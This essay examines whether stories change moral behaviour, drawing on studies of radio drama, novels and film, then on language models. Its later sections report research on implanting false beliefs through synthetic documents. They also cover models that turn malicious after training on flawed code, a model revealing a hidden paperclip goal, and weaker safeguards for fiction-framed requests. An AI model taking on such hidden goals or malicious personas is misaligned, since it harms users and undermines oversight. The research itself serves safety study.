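The best evidence that a story can change how people behave comes from a radio drama in Rwanda, where the 1994 genocide had left deep mistrust between Hutu and Tutsi. About ten years after the genocide, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran a field experiment in which groups of people in several communities listened for a year to *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a drama designed to reduce prejudice and violence. It follows two feuding villages and a couple who fall in love across the divide. Comparable groups listened to a health drama instead.

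Paluck reported in 2009 that *Musekeweya* had done little to change listeners' personal beliefs about prejudice and violence, but had changed what they thought other people in their society did and approved of, on matters such as intermarriage, trust and open disagreement. It also seemed to affect how listeners acted. At the end of the study, each group received a set of recordings and a machine to play them on, and had to decide how to share them. Groups that had heard the health drama tended to hand them to a local official without much argument. The *Musekeweya* groups discussed it more and were more inclined to manage the recordings together.

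This result differs from what most literary cognitivists would predict, because people's conduct changed without much change in their own convictions. Perhaps they behaved differently because they expected their neighbours to accept it. Listening together may have mattered as much as the plot, since a woman who hears her neighbours cheer for the couple learns something about them that she would not learn by reading alone. The experiment also involved few communities and a drama with a deliberate message, so it is a better guide to public campaigns than to the effects of reading *Middlemarch*.

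### Averages and careful readers

The experiments test the average effect of giving people fiction, while most philosophers in this debate are interested in what a careful reader can come to understand from a particular book. A small average effect is compatible with large gains for some readers. If one reader in five gained about three points on the eyes test, or 0.75 standard deviations, and the other four gained nothing, the average effect would be 0.15 standard deviations. The average could be the same if some readers gained more and others got worse.

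The tests may also miss the change that matters. The novel led the school secretary to see the yellow lunch tickets as humiliating, but it may not have made her better at telling "irritated" from "bored" in a photograph. A better test of her moral understanding would draw on Hills's list. Researchers could ask people before and after reading to explain what is wrong with the tickets, and then give them a similar case, such as the teacher who reads out the names of pupils who can't afford a trip.

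Evidence can still test the philosophers' claims. The claim that reading novels generally makes people better is a prediction about an average, and the experiments give it very little support. But giving a stranger on the internet one short story hardly tests Nussbaum's narrower claim about critical readers of a few novels. A fair test would assign a novel by James or Dickens, allow several weeks and some discussion, and compare the readers with a group that spent the same time on history. Until someone does this on a large enough scale, the experiments will neither refute Nussbaum's claim nor give Posner a reason to accept it.

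Small effects in people are an even poorer guide to how fiction would affect a learner that has only text. Adults in these experiments have already had many thousands of conversations, quarrels and apologies, so one more story can't add much. A learner without that experience would have to get all its knowledge of other minds from text, so fiction might make a much bigger difference to it. But if stories only prompt readers to use an ability they already have, a learner that lacked the ability would gain nothing in this way. Researchers could test this by training two language models on the same amount of text, one with novels and one with other writing in their place, and comparing how well they judge people.

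## Novels and the widening of moral concern

In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), the historian Lynn Hunt argues that novels changed politics when a large part of the European public took them up at about the same time in the eighteenth century. On her account, novels trained readers to feel for people unlike themselves and to take the interests of more people seriously, which helped make human rights thinkable. Experiments that give people one short story can't show the effects of such a widespread change in reading.

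### Feeling for a servant

Hunt's main examples are Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) and *Clarissa* (1747–48) and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie* (1761). All three consist of letters, and each has a heroine who wants more freedom than the people around her allow. Pamela is a servant whose employer, Mr B, tries to seduce her. When he asks whether she knows whom she is speaking to, she answers that she may well forget she is his servant when he forgets how a master should behave. Readers learn this from Pamela's letter to her mother, with no narrator in between.

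Hunt thinks that hundreds of pages of such letters taught readers that a servant has an inner life like theirs. Not everyone assumed this. In one story she retells, a Madame Duchâtelet undressed in front of her servants because she did not consider it proven that valets were men. In Hunt's view, the change in readers explains how Thomas Jefferson could call human equality "self-evident" in 1776 without arguing for it. The claim convinced readers who already felt that other people were like them. She also points out that "the rights of man" became a common phrase in France just after *Julie* appeared, though this is partly because Rousseau used it in his next book, *The Social Contract* (1762).

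In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker suggests that the growth of reading in general, including history and journalism, helped to end judicial torture, witch-hunts and eventually slavery. One of his reasons is that book production rose before most of these reforms, while ordinary incomes hardly rose.

The philosopher Richard Rorty thought that novels do more for moral progress than theory does. Cruel people often accept that it is wrong to mistreat human beings, but they don't count their victims as fully human. Rorty's examples include Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves. Rorty held that a sad story about one of the victims might change such people's minds, while a better argument for the principle won't. But people can also appeal to a principle to show whom it covers. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, used Jefferson's Declaration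 of Independence to accuse Americans of hypocrisy.

### From reading to law

The historical argument depends on four links:

1. More people read novels.
2. Novels widened their readers' sympathy.
3. Wider sympathy changed opinions about how to treat people.
4. Changed opinions changed the law.

There is good evidence that reading spread. Hunt reports that 8 new novels came out in France in 1701, 52 in 1750 and 112 in 1789. According to Literary Hub's *Did Novels of the Enlightenment Teach Empathy*, the reading public grew so fast that historians speak of a "reading revolution". But peasants made up as much as 80% of the French population and rarely read novels. Any effect novels had on the law must therefore have come through a minority, though it included most of the people who made the laws.

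The evidence that novels widened sympathy is mostly readers' letters. A retired officer told Rousseau that he had never wept such delicious tears as he did over Julie's death, and the publisher Panckoucke wrote that he had felt Julie's emotions pass through his own heart. So men could identify with a heroine. But readers who are unmoved by a book seldom write to its author, and a man could weep for Julie, a nobleman's daughter, without caring about his valet. Modern experiments find that fiction has only a small average effect on empathy. Hunt admits that the effect on readers who died two centuries ago is not easy to measure.

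Voltaire's opinion of judicial torture changed during the 1760s. In 1762 a court in Toulouse had Jean Calas, a Protestant, tortured and broken on the wheel for murdering his son, who had probably killed himself. Voltaire took up the case, but at first he attacked only the judges' religious bigotry, and he did not denounce judicial torture until 1766. Novels are an unlikely explanation for the change, since he had called Rousseau's novel *Julie* "this miserable trash". In the meantime he had eagerly read Cesare Beccaria's short treatise against torture and the death penalty. His case therefore counts against Rorty's view that theory does little to change moral opinions.

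Legal change did not follow novel-reading closely either. France ended judicial torture in stages between 1780 and 1789. But in Britain, where *Pamela* had caused a craze, Parliament acted in 1752 to make the punishment for murder more horrible, ordering surgeons to dissect murderers' bodies. By some estimates, the number of capital crimes there tripled during the century. Women's rights are even harder for the thesis to explain. Readers had wept over Pamela, Clarissa and Julie, yet French revolutionaries who supported rights for Jews and slaves actively opposed rights for women. Hunt replies that empathy made wider rights possible, though not everyone accepted them at once. This may be true, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because both the reforms and their absence would fit it.

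### Pity without rights

The historian Samuel Moyn, who reviewed the book for The Nation, accepts that compassion was one ingredient in the new demands for rights but calls the connection "a very loose one". People can pity a starving family without thinking it has a right to anything. The language of rights came from other sources, including Stoic philosophy, Christian natural law and seventeenth-century theories of the social contract. Sympathy for suffering also does little to explain why the declarations protected private property and freedom of speech.

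Moyn adds that pity can lead to violence. He cites Hannah Arendt's argument that it helped cause the Terror, in which the French revolutionary government executed thousands of its supposed enemies. Petitioners from Paris urged the national assembly to be inhuman out of pity and love for humanity. People who focus on visible cruelty can also overlook less dramatic wrongs, such as hunger and exhausting work.

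Moyn also argues that the modern human rights movement dates from the 1970s. This matters less, since novels could have widened sympathy in 1760 without founding that movement. The rival causes are a more serious problem. Hunt herself describes other changes of the period, such as new ideas about privacy and the body and fathers' declining authority. Any of these could have made people more sympathetic and also given them a taste for *Pamela*. Her choice of novels also makes it harder to isolate their effect. A review in the London Review of Books points out that she passes over the fiction that dealt most directly with injustice, such as Voltaire's *Candide*.

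### Two thousand plays

Mauricio Martins and Nicolas Baumard used word counts to test whether moral attitudes changed before or after revolutions. *The psychological origins of the first modern revolutions* (2020), an interview published by the Paris university ENS, explains their method. They analyzed about 2,000 English and French plays spanning three hundred years, choosing plays because novels were too rare early in that period. For each play, they divided the frequency of words related to cooperation by that of words related to dominance. This ratio rose over time in both countries, and the rise sped up before the English Civil War of 1642 and again before the French Revolution of 1789.

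The plays became kinder before the revolutions, which counts against the idea that the revolutions made them kinder but doesn't show that the plays caused the revolutions. Martins and Baumard treated the plays as a record of what writers and audiences already liked. They also found that rising income per person generally led to more cooperative language, whereas Pinker had thought that incomes rose too late to matter. If prosperity made people both fonder of gentle heroes and readier to demand a parliament, the plays would change before the revolution without helping to cause it.

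The ratio is also a crude measure. A play with 30 cooperation words and 20 dominance words scores 1.5. If the playwright cuts the dominance words to 15, the score rises to 2, though the play contains no more kindness than before. Two revolutions are very few cases from which to draw a general rule. The English Revolution began almost a century before *Pamela*, so the novels that interest Hunt can't have influenced it.

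### Stowe and her opponents

Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) is the best-known case of a novel changing politics. It sold about 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year. In one chapter, Senator Bird of Ohio comes home after voting for a law against helping runaway slaves. That evening Eliza, who has fled across a frozen river to stop a trader from taking her son, appears in his kitchen. Bird, who has thought of fugitives only as a word in a newspaper, drives her to safety himself before morning.

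Stowe wanted to move her readers as Eliza moves Bird, and many northerners said she had. But her book appeared two years after Congress passed a harsh law on fugitive slaves, which was already turning northerners against slavery. It took a civil war to end slavery. The story that Abraham Lincoln greeted Stowe as the little woman who had started the war first appeared in print decades later. It is reasonable to think she strengthened an existing movement, but nobody can say by how much.

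Stowe's sympathy also had limits. James Baldwin complained in 1949 that she could accept Tom only by making him endlessly forgiving, which falls far short of treating him as an equal.

Southern writers answered Stowe with more than twenty novels. In Mary Eastman's *Aunt Phillis's Cabin* (1852), an enslaved woman visits the North and turns down a chance to escape. In Caroline Lee Hentz's *The Planter's Northern Bride* (1854), an abolitionist's daughter marries a slaveholder and comes to admire life on his plantation. These writers used Stowe's methods, such as likeable characters and scenes of domestic affection, to make readers sympathize with slaveholders. Stowe's novel sold far better, but sales don't show whose account of slavery was true.

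### A novel, a film and the Klan

Half a century later, a stage version of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* made Thomas Dixon so angry that he began writing novels in reply. One of them, *The Clansman* (1905), glorified the Ku Klux Klan, a white terrorist group that had broken up in the 1870s. D. W. Griffith turned it into *The Birth of a Nation* (1915), which about a fifth of white American adults saw within two years. In a 2023 paper also titled *The Birth of a Nation*, the economist Desmond Ang compared 621 counties before and after the film arrived, which he could do because distributors took it from town to town for almost five years.

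A county was about four times as likely as usual to have a lynching in the month after the film opened. But this result depends on very few events, since only 15 of the counties had a lynching or race riot in the following year. By the usual test, chance alone would produce a rise this large about 6% of the time for lynchings and 30% for riots. Ang then assigned the counties random opening dates 500 times, and only two of these trials produced a larger rise in lynchings than the real dates.

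The film needed a proper theatre, so Ang estimated its effect on the Klan's revival by comparing counties that had a theatre in 1914 with counties that did not. In counties where getting the film depended on having a theatre, he estimated that a screening raised the probability of a Klan chapter by 1930 by more than 60 percentage points. The method works only if theatres had no other connection with the Klan. Consistent with that assumption, Ang found no link between theatres and Klan chapters in Kansas, where the governor had banned the film.

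Robert Kaestner's *A Critique of “The Birth of a Nation”* (2023) rejects these findings, calling the analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed". Kaestner thinks historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise after 1919 and its collapse after 1925. The Klan grew slowly until 1920, when it set up a recruiting department, so the film can't be the whole explanation. But the film's influence on the Klan's cross burning is hard to dispute. The original Klan never burned crosses. Dixon gave his fictional Klansmen the custom, Griffith filmed it, and the men who refounded the Klan in 1915 began by burning a cross on a mountain in Georgia.

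The film may not have changed many people's convictions. The counties where violence followed a screening already had more racial violence than the others, so Ang suspects that the film helped existing racists find one another. The radio drama in Rwanda also changed how people behaved more than what they privately believed, though its effects were much better.

The film also brought some people closer together. Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023) found in *Reconciliation Narratives* that after screenings, local newspapers used less divisive language about North and South. More men joined the navy, and parents more often gave babies names associated with the other side in the Civil War. Discrimination against black workers also increased. By inviting white northerners and southerners to unite against black Americans, the film widened their concern for each other and narrowed their concern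 for black Americans. Sympathy for one group in a story can make readers more hostile to anyone portrayed as a threat to that group.

### Models with the morals of one period

A language model trained only on the writing of Dixon's admirers would learn their circle of concern. Researchers can now study something close to this, because they have trained language models entirely on old writing. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a model trained on books from 1800 to 1875, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one trained on text up to 1913.

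Such models pick up the prejudices of their period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave two of them the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller one continued with an antisemitic stereotype, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one wrote in the style of a population study and invented contradictory statistics. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote an ordinary birth notice. The heading was leading, so the test shows that the models had learned the prejudice but not how often they would express it unprompted. The Classical Chinese model in *Lüshi-1840* (2026) likewise reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

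People tend to believe that earlier generations were more moral than their own. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants talk to a language model and try to predict its moral judgements. Some used Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English published before 1930, and others used a modern model. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to think the past more moral. But Talkie is also a weaker model, and Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that no available comparison model differs from it only in the dates of its training text.

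*Chronologic* (2026) also warns that Talkie can't establish what people in 1930 believed, because written records are a biased sample and a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that produced them. Slaveholders left far more writing than slaves did, as with Nat Turner's rebellion, so Douglass would be only a minority voice in a model trained on the texts of 1850.

### Learning the direction of change

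A model trained on text from many periods might learn how moral opinion changes, as well as what it was in each period. *ProgressGym* (2024) aims to make this possible, out of concern that AI systems trained on today's values would help entrench today's mistakes. It uses nine centuries of text and 18 models trained on different periods, and sets AI systems three tasks: keeping up with values as they change, predicting the next change, and handling the influence that people and AI systems have on each other's values.

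The simplest way to predict is to continue the latest trend:

next value = latest value + (latest value − previous value)

Extending a moral trend in a straight line can predict decline as well as progress. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that 80% of the texts from one century defend slavery and 60% from the next. The trend predicts 40% for the century after that, which would be progress. Now suppose that the share of popular American stories treating black characters with sympathy fell from 60% in Stowe's day to 30% in Dixon's. The same calculation predicts zero for the next period. A model trained on Polish newspapers up to 1918 might likewise have extended their hostility to Jews into the 1940s. It would have correctly predicted the direction much of Europe took, which was not moral progress.

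A learner would have to look at why opinions changed to tell progress from mere change. Douglass appealed to a principle that his opponents accepted, and he knew slavery from his own life. Griffith's film showed burning crosses, which were a factual error, though he reportedly offered $10,000 to anyone who could find one. A learner with enough historical records could notice such differences. It would still need a reason to prefer changes that rest on true beliefs and on the testimony of the people affected, and it couldn't get that reason from the trend in opinion alone.

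Old texts at least let us test this, since we know what happened later. In Li Ruzhen's *Flowers in the Mirror*, an early nineteenth-century Chinese novel, a merchant reaches a country where women rule. They pierce his ears and bind his feet, and he screams with pain. Most Chinese writing of the time took the binding of women's feet for granted. Researchers could train a model on Chinese text up to 1840 and ask it which customs of that time were hardest to defend. If its answer included footbinding and cited the merchant's pain as a reason, the model would have learned more from the novel than the opinions of the period.

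## What a story says and what it endorses

Li Ruzhen's novel presents foot-binding as torture, while Thomas Dixon's novels describe the violence of the Ku Klux Klan and present the Klansmen as heroes. Someone who learns morality from stories has to distinguish depicting cruelty from endorsing it. Readers often accept everything else in a story but reject its author's approval of a cruel act, even as something true only within the story. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance.

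### Why dragons are easier to accept than Giselda

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* traces the problem to David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). Hume had little trouble with old poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring, or with outdated ideas about how the world works. But he objected when a poet described vicious behaviour without condemning it, and wrote, "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments". Philosophers still disagree about whether "cannot" or "proper" matters more.

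Hume also notes in the essay that people seem to agree about morality partly because words such as "virtue" imply praise in every language. Nobody disputes Homer's general advice, but readers may object to the particular conduct he presents as heroic in Achilles. A poet and his readers can therefore agree that heroism is good but disagree widely about which conduct is heroic.

The standard modern example comes from Kendall Walton in 1994. A narrator says that Giselda "did the right thing" in killing her baby, because the baby was a girl. Readers who would accept a dragon in the same story do not accept that the killing was right. They conclude only that the narrator believes it. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls this a "doubling of the narrator", because readers become aware of somebody talking to them and want to answer, "That's what you think."

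### Four puzzles about a shooting

Brian Weatherson separated several questions that earlier writers had treated as one. In *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* (2004), he tells a very short story called "Death on a Freeway". Jack and Jill stand arguing in the fast lane of a busy road. The traffic is hardly worse than usual, but the drivers blame them for it, and a driver named Craig takes a gun from his glovebox and shoots them both. The story ends with the claim that Craig did the right thing, because Jack and Jill should have argued somewhere else.

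Weatherson asks why this last claim isn't true in the story. He could give Craig a gun by writing that Craig had one, but he can't make Craig's act right by writing that it was. *Poetic License* describes such cases as a breakdown in the author's authority. A separate puzzle is why readers don't imagine that Craig did the right thing, even for the length of the story. Weatherson also asks why the sentence jars when the others don't, and whether it makes the story worse as a work of fiction.

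One of these puzzles can arise without the other. Walton points out that a reader may recognise that something is true in a story without imagining it. For example, she may accept that a spaceship travels through eleven dimensions without knowing how to picture them. But when Shen-yi Liao, Nina Strohminger and Chandra Sekhar Sripada tested readers in 2014, they found that difficulty in imagining a claim correlated with difficulty in accepting it as true in the story.

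### Unable or unwilling

Walton suspects that readers can't imagine Giselda's act being right because they can't understand how right and wrong could depend on anything other than what they actually depend on. Weatherson develops this idea into an argument about what authors can do. Applied to Craig, the argument has four steps.

1. If Craig did the right thing, some lower-level fact made it right, such as what his victims had done or what would have happened otherwise.
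2. The author has already fixed those facts. Two people were arguing in the road, and drivers wrongly blamed them for the traffic.
3. Nothing in those facts makes it right to shoot them.
4. So the author can't make it right by adding a sentence.

A writer can put dragons in a story without this difficulty, because nothing else in the story rules them out. Weatherson's argument also applies outside morality. He imagines a version of *Don Quixote* in which the hero owns a television that is indistinguishable from an ordinary knife. Stephen Yablo asks readers to imagine that a maple leaf with five fingers is oval. Readers resist both claims, although neither is about right and wrong.

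Kathleen Stock objects that readers reject the claim about Giselda only because they can't think of a context that would make it true. If every girl in Giselda's town faced unspeakable slavery, some readers might agree that she did right. But her example supports Weatherson's view more than it undermines it, because Stock has changed the lower-level facts from those in Walton's sentence, where the baby's sex is the whole reason.

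Gendler thinks readers are mostly unwilling, rather than unable, to imagine such claims. She wrote a story in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven, and argues that readers can follow it by attending to one part at a time. If people can imagine a contradiction in arithmetic, impossibility alone can't explain why they resist the claim about Giselda. Gendler argues that readers of realistic fiction import real facts, such as how gravity works, to fill in what the author leaves out, and export some of what they read into their beliefs about the world. In Giselda's case, she thinks they suspect the author of wanting them to export the view that girls' lives matter less, so they refuse to imagine it.

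This doesn't explain the maple leaf, because nobody is afraid of coming to believe that such leaves are oval. Gendler also later gave desire a smaller role. But her account does explain why the leaf only confuses readers, while Giselda repels them. Weatherson's account better explains why a moral claim fails to be true in a story, and Gendler's better explains why readers won't imagine it and may think less of the work.

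Franzén, in *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance*, follows Hume in giving feelings the main role. On this view, readers' real feelings still determine what counts as right or wrong in a story. Walton's feeble knock-knock joke fits well, since an author can't make it hilarious by writing that the audience roared. The view also implies, uncomfortably, that an audience that felt no horror at lynching would find nothing to resist in Dixon, and many of his readers apparently didn't resist.

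### Genre and the person reading

In one of Liao, Strohminger and Sripada's two studies, people who were less familiar with a genre found it harder to imagine a morally deviant claim in a story of that genre and to accept it as true in the story. In the other, people reacted differently to the same claim when the genre changed. A reader may accept that a killing is right in an Aztec myth but reject the same claim in a realistic novel.

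This result counts against the idea that people can't imagine such things. Weatherson could reply that a myth brings its own lower-level facts, such as gods who will destroy the city unless someone dies. The finding about familiarity is also only a correlation, so reading many myths may weaken resistance, or people who resist less may enjoy myths more.

In *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, Kim, Kneer and Stuart concluded from their experiments that resistance depends on how weird a claim is, not on whether it evaluates or describes something. If they are right, moral claims are not a special case. But what seems weird depends on what people are used to, so readers in a society that tolerated infanticide might not resist the claim that Giselda was right to kill her baby. Individuals differ too, and Jessica Black and Jennifer Barnes argue that people's sensitivity to disgust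 influences how strongly they resist.

Resistance also depends on what readers happen to think about. Bradford Skow discusses *My Side of the Mountain* (1959), a children's novel in which a fourteen-year-old runs away from New York to live in a hollow tree. After several months his father comes to find him, admires the tree and goes home the next day. Skow accepted this as a child, and thinks most readers do, though many would call it bad parenting if asked. Readers can therefore absorb an author's moral outlook without noticing a claim they might have rejected.

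Prejudice can also affect what people resist. Adriana Clavel-Vazquez argues that audiences come to accept ruthless men, such as the drug-maker Walter White in *Breaking Bad*, more easily than equally ruthless women, because the women also break expectations about their sex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kris Goffin and Stacie Friend conclude that resistance can protect readers from harmful biases in fiction but can itself be biased. Relying on resistance as a filter would therefore be unwise.

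### What a reader can export

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Gendler's idea of export with a realistic novel about doctors in San Francisco. A reader might learn from it that Graves' disease can inflame the eyes as well as affect the thyroid, trusting the author much as she would trust an informant. By reflecting on the plot, she might also conclude that romances at work get complicated, but she would not conclude that the doctors exist.

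Stock says that novels such as *Uncle Tom's Cabin* invite readers to accept a conditional moral claim, that if the events were real, they would be wrong. A reader can judge that without knowing whether anyone like Tom ever lived. But to conclude that Americans were doing wrong in 1852, she also needs to know that such things were happening, and an invented story can't establish that. Stowe addressed this separately in 1853 by publishing *A Key to Uncle Tom's Cabin*, a collection of documents about real cases.

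This division also explains how Dixon could mislead readers whose moral principles were ordinary. He invented black villains who attacked white women, then had the Klan punish them. A reader who believed that communities may defend themselves could approve of the punishment without accepting a principle as strange as the one about Giselda. Weatherson's account predicts little resistance here, because Dixon supplied lower-level facts to support his verdict. The harm came when readers took what Dixon had invented about his characters and believed the same of real people.

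Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and their colleagues found in the 1990s that people come to believe false claims they read in fiction, such as the claim that mental illness is contagious. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006) had students read stories containing errors about well-known facts and then take a general-knowledge test. Students who were warned beforehand that the stories might contain errors still repeated them as answers. Those asked to press a key whenever they noticed an error repeated fewer, but still some. Readers apparently don't check fiction for accuracy unless something keeps reminding them to.

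### Predicting a cruel narrator

Pretraining has no built-in equivalent of resistance, because it rewards a model for continuing a cruel narrator as accurately as a kind one.

Training a model to predict text also rewards it for telling narrators apart. Suppose that half the narrators in a collection of stories are cruel and approve of a cruel act 90% of the time, while the others are kind and approve of it 2% of the time. A model that can't distinguish them does best by giving approval a probability of 0.46, and its average penalty is about 0.69. A model that recognises each type of narrator from the preceding pages can use 0.9 and 0.02 instead, which lowers the penalty to about 0.21. This gives the model a strong incentive to learn who approves of what, but nothing in the calculation favours the kind narrators over the cruel ones.

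A learner that recognises the narrator's view must also work out whether the author shares it. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck decides not to betray Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and believes he will go to hell for it. Twain expected readers to think better of Huck than he does of himself. A learner that took narrators at their word would conclude from the novel that helping Jim was wrong. To avoid this mistake, it has to use the rest of the book, including Jim's kindness to Huck, and what other people have written about the novel.

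Novels may help a model with some of this. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two BERT models, an early type of language model. Each was trained on 2 billion words, but only one model's training text included novels. Training on fiction improved predictions of words such as "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles. These words help show who is addressing whom and what is only possible. But the experiment tested word prediction, and a model might predict these words well without understanding Twain's irony.

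There is some evidence that models can discount what a narrator claims. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* also tested small additions to 2,939 disputes from Reddit. When the narrator added a remark such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the four models often became more likely to blame the narrator. This looks like Gendler's "That's what you think", but the models may simply have learned that Reddit users distrust people who protest their innocence. Presentation still affected their judgments. The shifts in point of view mentioned earlier changed 24.3% of verdicts, compared with 7.5% for minor edits such as changing the weather.

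Some older models struggled to treat a false statement as true within a story, which human readers seldom find difficult. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) reports on models asked to write stories in which a false statement was true. One small model, Zephyr, kept writing stories in which people disbelieved the statement until somebody proved it. The readers Hume describes would have accepted the statement at once and objected, if at all, to the story's morals.

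### Training on text marked as false

As part of a study of how deeply models take up false claims, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a disclaimer at the top of a document stops a model from taking its contents as true. The researchers had a language model write news reports, textbook passages and other documents that presented a false claim as fact, for instance that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

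A model counted as believing a claim deeply if it used the claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged and represented it internally much as it represented true statements. The related tasks might include writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Plausible false claims usually passed these tests, and the model often still defended them after four rounds of argument with another model. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a new law of gravity, held up less well.

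The team then added warnings. In one, they told the model that the document was synthetic and meant to make it believe something false, and in a longer version they identified the false parts. In another, they called it "a fake document from Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. When asked directly, the models easily recognised that documents with warnings were untrustworthy, but training on those documents still changed what they believed. Marsh and Fazio's students had done something similar, though perhaps for quite different reasons.

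Slocum and colleagues found one method that did work. They trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer acted as if it believed them. The team suggests that training had changed how the model played a role but not its ordinary answers. Similar instructions at the top of documents helped less.

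This makes it hard to predict what models export from novels. A novelist is pretending, which suggests that a model might keep the contents separate, but few novels begin with an instruction to pretend. The experiment used imitation non-fiction and tested factual claims, and the researchers say that implanting values needs separate study. Dixon's novels show why the factual result still matters. If a model took up his invented facts about black Americans, it could reach some of his conclusions using principles that most people accept. (Stories about AI characters raise a related worry about what models learn to expect of themselves.)

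*FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models trained on documents about invented events became better at predicting answers to questions about those events, but no better at real trivia. So the models learned what happened in the documents, but the result doesn't show whether they also treated the events as real.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested how well models distinguish real things from fictional ones. They asked models whether each thing was real or fictional and recorded the probability of the answer "real". The score is the average probability for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so a model that separates them perfectly scores 1 and one that can't separate them at all scores 0. Training a model on documents about a single false fact made it worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the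 Ondari River.

A model may be less likely to mistake famous inventions such as Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, for fact, because many reviews, articles and conversations treat them as invented. If so, a model learns that something is fictional more reliably from many other texts than from one notice at the top of a page. Far fewer texts discuss an obscure novel from 1905, so a model would be more likely to mistake its inventions for fact.

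Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model on thousands of false facts, stating each one before the document that assumed it. When given a new false fact in its prompt, the trained model answered simple questions as though the fact were true, without citing the prompt, 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. Yet the trained model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones. This resembles a reader who accepts the premise set out at the start of a fantasy novel while reading it and drops it afterwards. The training also included true facts and ordinary instructions, so stating the premise first may not fully explain the results.

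### Dark stories in the prompt

A story in the prompt can also influence a model, without any training. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, collected 300 negative narratives. Of these, 100 were accounts of killings adapted from real criminal cases, and 200 described everyday wrongs such as deception, violence and invasion of privacy. They compared how ten models answered the Moral Scenarios questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice tests, with and without these narratives placed before the questions.

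Average accuracy fell by between 12% and 31%. GPT-4.1-mini went from 60.0% correct to 49.2% after the killings, a relative fall of 18%, and Mistral-7B went from 52.7% to 38.7%. One larger model, Nemotron-49B, hardly changed. These figures don't show that the models became more tolerant of wrongdoing, since accuracy would also fall if a model started calling harmless acts wrong. Yu and colleagues describe no comparison with neutral stories of the same length, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the cruelty and how much from putting a lot of irrelevant text before the questions.

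First-person narratives had a stronger effect than third-person versions of the same events. Readers of a novel know from its cover that the "I" who confesses to a murder is a character. A model given the same confession in a prompt may have no such sign, and could reasonably attribute it to the user. But knowing that a text is fiction doesn't remove every risk, because models sometimes apply safeguards less strictly to requests presented as fiction.

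## Language models as simulators of characters

To continue a murderer's confession convincingly, a language model has to write as the murderer would. When it gives a polite answer about friendship, it may also be writing as a character, in this case a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), written for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If they are right, a story could change how a model behaves by changing which character it plays, even if the story taught it no new fact or concept.

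### One character among many

According to the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to produce many personas, or characters with their own traits and habits. It learns them because it predicts text better when it keeps track of what each person knows and wants, as with Joan and Petra.

Post-training then selects one persona, which the three researchers call the Assistant, as the model's usual character and refines its traits. Developers can get a rough version of this persona without post-training. If they give a pretrained model several conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully, followed by a new question, the most likely continuation is another helpful answer.

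The best evidence for this view comes from training that had surprisingly wide effects. Researchers trained models to write code with security flaws, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The persona selection model explains this as an inference about what sort of character would write such code. To use invented numbers, suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the Assistant is honest rather than malicious. An honest assistant would write a flaw 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. A single flawed program changes the odds to 9 × 0.01 against 1 × 0.5, which makes malice about 85% likely.

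If the user had asked for flawed code, honest and malicious assistants would be about equally likely to supply it, so the odds would stay at 9 to 1. In experiments, adding such a request prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the code was the same. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches her to bully, and praising her for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches her to act.

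Models also sometimes describe themselves as if they were people or fictional AIs. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a standard goal in stories about AI takeover. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded this.

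Post-training seems to reuse characters that the model could already produce, and some evidence for this comes from inside the models. In GPT-4o, the internal pattern that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour after narrow training was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that researchers found directions for character traits early in pretraining and could still change the finished model's behaviour by pushing its activity along them. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be one-sided, because current tools may be better at finding reused patterns than new ones.

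### Whether the character is in charge

Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything besides the Assistant drives a model's behaviour. On what they call the operating system view, the language model only runs the character, and any goals belong to the character. On the opposite view, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. If so, teaching the Assistant good morals would not be enough, because the model could stop playing the Assistant and act on its own goals.

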